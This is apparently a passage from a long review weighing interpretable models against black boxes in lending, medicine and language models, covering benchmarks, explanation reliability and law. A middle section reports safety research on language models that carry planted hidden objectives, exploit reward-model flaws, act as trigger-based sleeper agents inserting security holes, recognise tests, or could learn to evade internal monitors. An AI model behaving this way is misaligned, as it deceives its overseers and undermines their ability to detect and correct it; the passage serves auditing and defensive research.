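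Over 386 evaluations, this method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model. In 266 of them, it did better than CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The lender can show each applicant an exact calculation, but Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the applicant's data affected the choice of similar cases. Each applicant may also get a different rule, so two people with the same debt can lose different amounts for it, and the lender can't publish one rule that covers everybody.

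### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, divide cases between a readable model and a black box. One version checks each case against a set of rules for a positive outcome, then a set for a negative one. If no rule applies, the case goes to the black box. Wang and Lin call the share of cases that the rules decide the model's "transparency", and their training method balances it against accuracy and the length of the rules. The method needs only the black box's outputs, so it works even if another company owns the black box and keeps it secret.

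Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and the rules decide 70% of them. With invented figures for the rest, the results might look like this:

| | Rules | Black box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| Wrong decisions | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Applications refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |

If the black box would have been right about 672 of the 700 easier cases, using it for every case would have produced 912 correct decisions. The lender therefore gives up 0.7 percentage points of accuracy to make 70% of its decisions interpretable.

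But the people who most need an explanation are often in the other 30%. In this example, the rules explain only 40% of the refusals and 37% of the mistakes. An applicant whom the black box refuses learns only that no rule covered her case. Wang and Lin suggest explaining these cases post hoc, but such explanations may not be faithful to how the black box made its decision. A lender could avoid some of this by letting the black box approve applications but sending its proposed refusals to a person, which would add 120 reviews.

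### Hidden information in named concepts

Even a correct calculation can mislead if a concept carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a network scores loan applicants partly on "stable employment", and rates men 0.80 on this concept but women with identical work records 0.75. The lender would see exactly how much "stable employment" contributed to each score, but not that the concept also carries information about gender. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can happen because training rewards better predictions, and passing extra information through the concepts may improve them.

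Madsen and colleagues try to prevent leakage by sometimes replacing the network's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels during training, so that the later stages can't use information hidden in the estimates. They do this at every step early on, but only some of the time later, because the finished model has to work from its own estimates. Some leakage is therefore still possible. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and the overlap shrank as their models grew. However, the penalty detects only linear relationships, and it doesn't test whether a named concept represents only what it is named for.

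Another option is to limit how much information each concept can carry. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes networks that must express their activity in a fixed vocabulary of patterns, which often turn out to be meaningful without any labels. A pattern that is either present or absent can hide less information than a concept whose strength is a number with many decimal places, though thousands of patterns together could still hide a lot. An auditor could test any of these models by trying to predict gender from concepts that should be unrelated to it.

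### How much ability the constraints cost

Sutton's argument about computation suggests another objection. If general methods keep beating methods built on human knowledge, a model that has to use 33,000 human concepts should fall behind one that can learn its own. Steerling-8B partly avoids this problem because it also has unnamed concepts, but the more it relies on them, the less its users can read. Gao and colleagues, like Hendrycks and Hiscott, think advanced models may have no simple description. Even if they do have one, a sparse model's circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large.

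Madsen and colleagues reply with measurements from ordinary networks and networks with a concept module, trained across a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. All four of their measures of interpretability improved with scale. Their evidence on performance is less clear than they suggest, because the concept library was the same size in every model. It made up about 89% of a network with 10 million weights, which handicapped the smallest models and probably made the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

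Steerling-8B appears to be the largest language model of this kind. It has two-thirds as many weights as the version of Gemma-3 that Tripathy and Buckmann studied. Its developers report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. This is encouraging, but the comparison is the developers' own, and the gap could be due to the concept module, the shorter training or differences in the data. Training an otherwise identical model on the same data without the module would isolate the module's effect.

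## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes depends on her claim that interpretable models usually predict just as well. Researchers can now test this on dozens of tabular datasets. On average, the best-known modern interpretable model is less accurate than the best black boxes, but the gap varies widely, and on some datasets about people's finances it is close to zero.

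### The early evidence

Some of the first evidence came from lending. In 2001, Hoadley's credit scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network, but the comparison used only one dataset, and the network had 2,000 weights, which is very few by today's standards.

Hoadley's company, by then called FICO, held a public competition in 2018. It released anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and asked entrants to train a black box to predict who would repay and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. It sorted the input variables into small groups, such as those about missed payments, calculated a risk score for each group and combined the scores. The team reported that the model was about as accurate as the best black boxes it could train, and FICO gave it an award. This result is better evidence than Hoadley's because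 anyone could use the data to try to beat the model. But it came from only one dataset, and a noisy one of the kind that suits Rudin's methods.

People who believe that interpretability always reduces accuracy have sometimes had even less evidence. The well-known DARPA chart of this trade-off, which Rudin criticises, was not based on any data. She also thinks it would be unfair to test the idea by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. A fair test needs a modern interpretable model and many datasets.

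### How an explainable boosting machine works

The interpretable model in the largest recent comparison is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed. It is a generalized additive model with some pairwise terms:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each x is an input variable, each f is a curve or, for a pair of variables, a grid of values, and b is a starting value. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

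Suppose b is −2.0, which alone gives a 12% risk of default. A recent missed payment adds 1.3 to an applicant's score, high debt adds 0.4 and a long credit history subtracts 0.2. A pairwise term adds 0.5 because she has both a missed payment and high debt. Her total score is 0, so her risk is 50%, and a loan officer can check every step.

The training algorithm builds the curves from small decision trees. It fits a tree to the model's current errors using only one variable, such as income, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. Then it does the same with the next variable, cycling through all the variables many times. Since each tree uses only one variable, the algorithm can add up the income trees to get a single income curve. It then looks for pairs of variables that would explain some of the remaining errors, and adds terms for the most useful ones.

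LightGBM, a popular black box, also adds up many trees that correct earlier errors, but each of its trees can use many variables. One branch might apply only to young applicants with high debt and no savings, so nobody can sort the trees into separate curves. Because the two methods are otherwise so similar, comparing them shows fairly directly how much the additive form reduces accuracy.

Even an additive model can be hard to read. If a dataset has 1,000 input variables, few people will study all 1,000 curves.

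### The TabArena comparison

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. They chose the datasets by hand from 1,053 in 13 earlier benchmarks, rejecting, among others, duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images or text, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. They also left out problems in which the test cases should come from a later period than the training cases. The datasets they kept range in size from 748 blood donors to 150,000 borrowers.

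For each dataset, the researchers repeatedly set aside a third of the cases for testing. They tuned most models by trying the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings, and using further tests within the remaining two-thirds to choose the best. Several of the researchers had helped to develop black boxes in the comparison, but the explainable boosting machine's developers supplied the range of settings for it.

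Most of the results, including those for the boosting machine, are averages over eight versions of a model trained on overlapping parts of the data. Averaging usually makes predictions more accurate. A bank that wanted a single set of curves might have to use one version, which could be slightly less accurate.

The researchers ranked the models with Elo ratings, a system that also ranks chess players. A model's rating depends on how often it beats the others, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A should beat B on this share of datasets:

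1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Tuned LightGBM had a rating of 1,450, and the tuned boosting machine had 1,236. With a 214-point lead, LightGBM should win on about 77% of datasets (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.535))). This percentage is calculated from the ratings rather than counted from actual wins.

Interpretable models did better against older black boxes. A tuned random forest, the kind of model Breiman rated so highly, had only 1,150 points, so the boosting machine should beat it on about 62% of datasets. Tuned linear models were far behind both, at 882 points. Anyone who judged interpretable models by linear ones would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

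### How large the gap is

An Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a huge one. To measure the size of the differences, Erickson and colleagues calculated what they call improvability:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error × 100%.

The lowest error is the error of the method that did best on the same dataset. If a model's error is 0.20 and the lowest is 0.17, its improvability is 0.03 / 0.20, or 15%. The researchers then average this figure over all the datasets.

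"Error" here is measured differently for each type of outcome, and never as the share of wrong decisions. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is 1 minus the AUC, where the AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For outcomes with several categories, it is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right category. For numerical outcomes, it is the typical distance between the prediction and the truth, with large misses counting extra.

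Tuned LightGBM had an average improvability of 9.0%, and the tuned boosting machine had 15.0%. If both figures came from one dataset, the lowest error would be 91% of LightGBM's error and 85% of the boosting machine's. The boosting machine's error would then be 0.91 / 0.85 = 1.07 times LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.850, the boosting machine would have about 0.839. This is only a rough estimate of the gap, because averages over many datasets don't convert exactly.

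The individual datasets differ greatly from this average. The table gives the errors of both tuned models on eight of them:

| What the models predict | LightGBM's error | Boosting machine's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which borrowers will get into financial trouble | 0.134 | 0.135 | +0.7% |
| Who will be a good customer | 0.259 | 0.255 | −1.5% |
| Complications of a heart attack | 0.453 | 0.446 | −1.5% |
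| Which data scientists will change jobs | 0.197 | 0.200 | +1.5% |
| How long a food delivery will take | 7.378 | 7.424 | +0.6% |
| Whether an object in the sky is a star, galaxy or quasar | 0.073 | 0.081 | +11% |
| How strongly a chemical acts on a biological target | 0.758 | 0.859 | +13% |
| How much noise an aircraft wing makes | 1.480 | 1.955 | +32% |

These examples fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems. Nobody can predict a borrower's next two years from a few columns of data, but a wing in a wind tunnel makes nearly the same sound each time the conditions are the same. That sound probably depends on combinations of three or more variables, which the boosting machine's curves and pairs can't represent. The number of variables can't be the problem, since the wing dataset has only five. Such combinations may matter for borrowers too, but they are much harder to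 find in noisy data, so a model loses less accuracy by leaving them out.

Other datasets fit the pattern less well. The boosting machine's error was about 7% higher when predicting who would respond to a marketing campaign, which is surely a noisy problem, and only 2% higher when predicting chemicals' toxicity to fish. The researchers didn't measure how noisy each dataset was, so the comparison above is suggestive at best.

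### The leaderboard in October 2026

Black boxes have improved a great deal since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard for the same 51 datasets. The leaderboard has 99 entries because it lists versions of the same model separately. Tabular foundation models take the top ten places.

| | Place | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% |
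| LightGBM, tuned | 32 | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned, several settings combined | 58 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 61 | 1,220 | 21.2% |

According to these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the tuned boosting machine on about 50 of the 51 datasets. By the same rough conversion as before, the boosting machine's error is about a fifth larger than Kumo-Tabular's. If Kumo-Tabular had an AUC of 0.850, the boosting machine would have about 0.818, a loss that many organisations would consider serious.

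The boosting machine's improvability has risen since 2025 because the lowest errors fell, so the machine hasn't necessarily become less accurate. A fall in the lowest error can also shrink the difference between two models' improvabilities when neither model has changed. For example, if two models have errors of 0.18 and 0.20 and the lowest error falls from 0.17 to 0.10, their improvabilities rise from 6% and 15% to 44% and 50%. This may be why the difference between LightGBM and the boosting machine fell from 6.0 percentage points to 3.5.

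The report also ranks the models separately for classification (predicting a category) and regression (predicting a number). LightGBM should beat the boosting machine on about 65% of the classification datasets and 88% of the regression ones. By a rough count, two-thirds of the classification datasets concern the health, finances or behaviour of people and companies, while more than half of the regression datasets contain physical or chemical measurements. So, as Rudin would expect, the additive form seems to lose more accuracy on the regression datasets, which are less noisy, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

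The foundation models' lead follows this pattern less closely. The boosting machine's improvability is 22.7% on classification and 16.9% on regression, so the best methods reduce its error by more on classification, the supposedly noisier group. This may be partly because some classification problems are nearly solved, so tiny differences in error become large percentages. On a set of steel samples in the 2025 results, for example, a foundation model had an error of 0.016 and the boosting machine had 0.036. Both models did well, but the boosting machine's improvability was 56%.

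### Whether the results refute the Rashomon argument

Rudin argues that noisy problems tend to have many models that perform almost equally well, and that some of these are probably simple. Elo ratings can't refute this, because a model can lose almost every comparison and still be nearly as good as the winner. On the borrower dataset, for example, the best models in 2025 had an AUC of 0.867 and the tuned boosting machine had 0.865.

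An average error a fifth higher than the leader's is harder for her to dismiss. If gaps of that size were common on noisy datasets, the claim that interpretable models usually do as well would be wrong, at least for this kind of model. If they came almost entirely from problems like predicting wing noise, the results would support her. Neither leaderboard sorts its results by noise, but researchers could estimate the noise in each dataset and check whether the gap shrinks as the noise increases.

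The way developers train foundation models gives another reason to look at noisy data separately. These models learn from artificial tables, and developers discard tables whose input variables hardly help to predict the outcome. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on one such model, describes a typical check. The developers fit a collection of decision trees to each table and reject the table if the trees can't reliably beat a constant prediction. Cheng and colleagues use a similar filter and warn that it removes noisy tasks with weak signals, which they say resemble many real-world datasets. Their model may therefore do worse on such data.

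This warning only weakly supports Rudin. The filter affects the artificial training tables, not the benchmark, which still contains plenty of noisy real data. It also rejects only tables with almost no signal. An AUC of 0.867 is far better than guessing, so a table like the borrower data would pass easily. Cheng and colleagues haven't measured whether their model does worse on weak signals, and even if it does, an interpretable model might do no better.

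A rule list or scoring system might suit a particular dataset better than the explainable boosting machine. Some researchers have also built foundation models whose calculations people can partly follow, with little loss of accuracy. Newer benchmarks still leave out most interpretable models. Cheng and colleagues also report results on 142 datasets that include data collected over time, but the only interpretable models among the 41 entries are linear ones, which came well below LightGBM, as they did in TabArena.

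### What a benchmark can't measure

A benchmark compares models on fixed data, but people can use an interpretable model to find errors in the data. Rudin's team did this with data on New York's manholes, and correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to create better input variables for any dataset, and that doing so could change the ranking.

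The best-known example is a 2015 study in which Rich Caruana of Microsoft and his colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their additive model with pairwise terms, a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine, was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Its curves also showed that it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

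A black box could have learned the same pattern and scored well because of it, since the test patients had received the same intensive care. Doctors who saw the asthma term in the interpretable model could remove it, though this might slightly lower the model's test score. A model can therefore score slightly higher on a benchmark because of a pattern that would do harm in use.

The less accurate model is safer only if someone looks at the curves, recognises the mistake and knows how to correct it. Otherwise, the hospital gives up accuracy without gaining safety.

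### Images and text

The gap is much larger for images if people must be able to follow the whole calculation. On the standard collection of handwritten digits, a linear model that gives each pixel a weight misclassifies about 8% of the digits, while good neural networks misclassify fewer than 0.5%. Digits are an easy case because each one is centered in its picture. In ordinary photographs, a dog can appear anywhere and at any size, so a fixed weight for each pixel is almost useless. Erickson and colleagues excluded at least 16 datasets of handwritten digits and letters because they considered it outdated to treat such problems as tabular.

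Accuracy falls much less if people accept a model that is only partly interpretable. Rudin reports that her prototype networks and her team's simplified mammogram model were both almost as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

For text, the accuracy gap depends on the task. A company can separate complaints from other messages by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights. This often works fairly well because a word such as "refund" is good evidence of a complaint by itself. It works less well when the meaning depends on word order or sarcasm. For writing essays or computer programs, no fully interpretable model exists to compare with a large language model. Researchers can only measure the disadvantages of making a model partly interpretable. These seem modest for Steerling-8B, at least on its developers' own tests, but enormous for OpenAI's sparse networks because of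 the extra computation they need.

### When a small loss of accuracy matters

Suppose a hospital's black box misses 100 of 1,000 cancers each year. If an interpretable model missed 7% more, seven more patients would go undiagnosed, and the hospital would need a very good reason to choose it. If it missed 0.7% more, the difference would be less than one patient a year, and doctors might easily make up for it by catching a mistake in the model. These percentages resemble those in the earlier comparisons with LightGBM, but a hospital would have to count the missed cancers itself, because the same change in AUC can mean more missed cancers or fewer, depending on where the hospital sets its threshold.

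For an individual borrower, the difference can be too small to notice. If we picked 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who later got into trouble and one who didn't, tuned LightGBM would give the first a higher risk in about 866 pairs, and the boosting machine would in about 865. Each model's result varied by about twice that difference from one test sample to another.

A bank with £10 billion of loans might still care about a slightly better ranking, since saving 0.05% of their value would be worth £5 million. The bank would keep that money, but a refused applicant could not see exactly how it had calculated her score.

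The largest differences in the table of eight datasets come from chemistry, astronomy and engineering, where no applicant or patient needs an explanation. An engineer designing a quieter wing has little reason to accept an interpretable model with a 32% larger error, especially if she can check the opaque model's predictions in a wind tunnel.

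## Whether explanations of large networks can be relied on

No interpretable model can replace a large language model, so people who want to know why one behaves as it does need explanations of the network itself. Researchers have used such explanations to find faults that colleagues planted in models and to learn that some good test results were misleading. But simpler methods often work just as well, and some convincing explanations later turned out to be incomplete.

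### Searching for a planted objective

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

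Three of the four teams worked out the objective. Amodei cites this exercise as early evidence for his plan to scan models, but it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could search the network's training data as well as examine its weights with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model. Searching the training data is especially helpful when someone has planted the fault there, and an auditor of a commercial model may have no such clue.

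A fairer test would give two groups the same access, except that only one would have interpretability tools. Experiments with automated auditors, which are language models that investigate other models, come closer to this. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading internal activity have not clearly helped these auditors. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.

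### Signs of hidden behaviour

Internal activity has been more useful when researchers knew what they were looking for. Researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security holes when the year was 2024. In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe, a simple classifier of internal activity, without using any examples of the bad behaviour. They based it on the difference between the model's activity after a "yes" and after a "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished triggered cases from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99.

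The probe detected behaviour in this model that tests using only prompts from 2023 would have missed. But researchers had planted the behaviour, and it may have been easier to detect than a fault that arises by accident.

Developers also use internal evidence when they assess models for release. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests and learned that its perfect safety score was misleading. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes Anthropic's analysis of internal activity in a 2025 safety audit among its examples of specific, well-tested uses of interpretability.

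Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 anyway. Anthropic's recent system cards routinely include evidence from inside the models, but that doesn't show that the evidence changed any decision. A more persuasive case would be a model that passed every behavioural test but that its developer held back because of something researchers found inside it.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler tool, an ordinary probe, for detecting harmful requests to a language model. The probe, which gives each number in the network's activity a weight and adds up the results, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak missing from its training data. Classifiers that used only an autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half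 the gap, and the team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

One likely reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses information that a probe can use. The task also favoured the probe, because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which matters more in an audit.

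The concepts an autoencoder suggests depend partly on chance. If researchers train one twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to return, while rare ones vary much more. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since the feature an auditor most needs may be rarely active.

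Simple methods also do well at changing a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They complain that many studies skip such comparisons and use small models or artificial tasks.

### An intervention that depended on the format of a list

A web agent is a language model that browses websites for a user by choosing actions such as clicking and typing. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that sometimes invents parts of a page. They gave a model with about 7 billion weights a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box on a page that had none.

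A probe could predict these mistakes with an AUC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything. The researchers then shifted the model's activity along the probe's direction, which corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into mistakes. At those rates, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would make about 96 mistakes instead of 326.

However, much of the benefit disappeared when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. The probe had apparently found something correlated with mistakes in one format, not a general cause of them. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem with other interventions of this kind, and warn that they fail silently. For example, nothing alerts the developer if a shift that reduces toxic language stops working on new slang.

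Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. Their best adjustment to individual parts corrected only 8.9% of them, and ready-made sparse autoencoders offered no interpretable features that explained them. A developer could prevent these mistakes with ordinary software that checks each action against the list. Explaining why the mistakes happened was harder, and the interpretability methods only partly succeeded.

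### Three inferences that do not follow

Barez and colleagues warn that people may trust a model too much after receiving a partial or mistaken explanation of it. They reject three inferences that make such overtrust more likely.

A stand-in such as a transcoder may predict a block's output well without performing the same computation as the block. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050, but an engineer who studied only the second program would not find a fault in the first one's loop.

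Reconstruction isn't always accurate either. When researchers replaced all the neuron blocks of an 18-layer language model with transcoders, the modified model chose the same next word as the original on only about half the prompts. Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. They suggest making corresponding changes inside the stand-in and the original and checking whether both respond the same way.

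A circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be the only route to it. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the web agent's representation of the action list, some of its valid choices changed, as expected if it was reading the list. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier and could recover it from the record of its past actions. A correct account of how it reads the list could therefore miss this second route. This matters for safety because researchers might disable one circuit for deception while another continues to produce it.

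A plausible label does not show that a feature affects anything. For example, a feature might respond to every mention of race in a loan application but not influence the decision. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything its label doesn't cover.

Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a study that trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. Automated scoring gave the resulting labels scores similar to those for trained networks.

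### An explanation that researchers revised twice

Even very small networks have misled careful researchers. In the best-known case, networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two permutations and has to pick the one that matches their combined effect. It has one hidden layer, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so it should be among the easiest networks to explain.

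In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They thought it sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place. In the simplest case, it sorts them into even and odd, depending on how many swaps of two objects each permutation takes. One neuron receives +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, plus −1 if the right permutation is even and +1 if it is odd. The total is 2 when the left is even and the right is odd, and 0 or −2 otherwise.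 The neuron outputs only positive totals, so it is active only when the answer is odd. Other neurons help determine whether a particular object ends up in a particular place, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the network, and said they had completely reverse-engineered it. They also admitted that being confident about such conclusions was "incredibly difficult", even in such a simple setting.

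Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had noticed something real but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues argue that the network uses a set of vectors that each permutation rearranges. In networks for four objects, for example, these vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation moves the corners onto one another.

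They tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score was above every other score. Then they calculated the maximum difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also choose the right answer. If the difference could change the lead by 8, the explanation can't guarantee that the network chooses correctly for that input.

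Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks, all of which answered every question correctly. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The guarantee from the coset explanation was 0% for all 100. A poor guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the calculation may be too cautious. But many of the networks without a good guarantee did differ from their explanation, and the researchers claim to understand only about half of the 100.

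They also repeated the earlier alterations on a network that could not have worked in the way Stander and colleagues described, and the results pointed in the same direction. Changing a pattern can show that it affects an output, but a whole explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. Much of the research on large models relies on similar interventions, so it could have the same problem.

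Before training a network, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, predicted part of what it would learn. From the table of right answers, they calculated which 16-dimensional part of the network's 120-dimensional space of representations it would need to handle new pairs of permutations. When they confined the representations to this part from the start, the network reached 95% accuracy on new pairs after a median of 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 normally. A prediction like this is less likely to succeed by chance than an explanation fitted to a finished network, but it depends on mathematics that has no known equivalent for ordinary language.

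### Testing a stand-in on every point in a range

Ladner and Althoff apply mathematical guarantees to language models. They develop a way to measure how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the network it is supposed to explain. They don't prove that interpretation is impossible, although the title of their paper suggests it.

They start with a sentence and several paraphrases of it, and record the network's activity in one layer at a chosen word. Each number in this activity varies between a lowest and a highest value. The set H contains every combination of numbers within these ranges, and they call it a box. If M(h) is the output of a block of neurons for activity h, and T(h) is the transcoder's prediction, the two are equivalent within δ when

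|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ for every output and every h in H.

For a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activity itself, h takes the place of M(h).

Their main theorem is that whenever their algorithm certifies a value of δ, the difference stays within δ everywhere in the box, including at untested points. The algorithm works with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 3 and has a weight of 2, and another lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of −1, their weighted sum must lie between 1 and 6. These ranges usually become wider than necessary as they pass through a network, so the algorithm may fail to certify a small difference even when the actual difference is small.

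A second result guarantees that a feature will stay among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others could ever reach its lowest possible strength. The overlap between two lists of 20 features is the number that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If s features are certain to remain, this overlap must be at least s / (40 − s).

They then searched the boxes for points where the features changed most, using models from five families. For paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and the stand-in. An overlap of 0.27 means the two lists share eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, where 0.05 means about two shared features. In one example, the features related to biology dropped out of the top of the list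 for a request about culturing a sample, so a safety monitor that relied on them might have let the request through.

These figures probably overstate the risk from ordinary paraphrases, because the search could choose any point in the box, including many that may not correspond to a real sentence. Some changes in the features may also accurately reflect changes in the network, since GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

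Ladner and Althoff cut the difference they could certify by about 90% by retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to match the network throughout each box. The new autoencoder also used an average of 14 active features instead of 74. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain.

The researchers have not yet verified a whole model. That would require showing that every possible output of one block falls inside the box checked for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small. Larger boxes quickly make the guarantees useless. When the researchers made the box 50 times wider in each direction, the typical difference they could certify for the original autoencoder rose from 11 to 51,200. They think better algorithms, and networks designed to be easy to verify, could close the gap.

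### The cost of explaining larger models

Some of the most informative methods become expensive as models grow. Circuit tracing can use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature from one layer helps to predict the outputs of all later layers. For a network with L layers and d numbers of activity in each, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

(e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L),

where e is the number of features for each number of activity. If a 40-layer network became twice as deep and twice as wide, its transcoders would need about 15 times as many weights.

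Training a set for a model with 9 billion weights took about 3,844 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips. Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for the largest models. That may be too pessimistic for a rich developer. At an assumed $3 an hour, training this set would have cost less than $12,000, and Anthropic has already traced circuits in its own commercial models.

Human work may be harder to scale, because someone has to interpret and test a separate graph for each prompt. Probes need far fewer resources to train and run, but they detect only what researchers have chosen to look for.

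### Finding a mechanism and showing that none exists

Researchers can show that a model recognises tests by finding one internal pattern that accompanies this recognition and showing that altering it changes the model's behaviour. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is harder, because they would have to rule one out everywhere in the network, including in whatever their stand-ins fail to reproduce.

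Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a network's computations. Suppose the team had put the chance that such a circuit existed at 10%, and had thought that it was equally likely to be anywhere and that they would recognise it if they saw it. Finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 7% (0.07 / 0.97). If they had examined 90%, it would fall to about 1%. In practice, nobody knows how to measure the share examined, and researchers can fail to recognise a mechanism even when they examine it.

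The survey therefore recommends reporting exactly what a search covered. A developer could say that it found no deception circuit among the tenth of connections with the largest measured effects, but it shouldn't say that no such circuit exists. Even the narrower statement could become less reassuring if developers repeatedly train models to satisfy an internal monitor, because the models may learn to represent the same information in a form the monitor doesn't detect.

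Mathematical proof could in principle support a stronger claim, because it can cover cases that nobody has tested. Wu and colleagues proved that their networks were accurate, but this was possible only because every pair of permutations has one right answer. Nobody has an equally exact definition of deception, so researchers can't yet state the theorem they would need to prove.

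## Whether the law favours interpretable models

Explanations of black boxes are often unreliable, but the law in Europe and the United States mostly allows lenders to use them. Rudin wants interpretable models for decisions such as home loans, but none of the main laws requires them. Several of these laws give people a right to an explanation, and the others require or recommend only documents and tests.

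| Rules | What they call for | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | An explanation, if a fully automated decision seriously affects someone | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An explanation, as well as documents and tests | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | An explanation, limited to the main reasons for refusing credit | In force |
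| US guidance on banks' models | Documents and tests, as advice only | In force since April 2026 |
| US exemption for clinical software | An explanation that a clinician can review, as a condition of the exemption | In force |
| California and New York laws on the most capable AI models | Documents and tests | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

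A phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached its result, it replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the decision.

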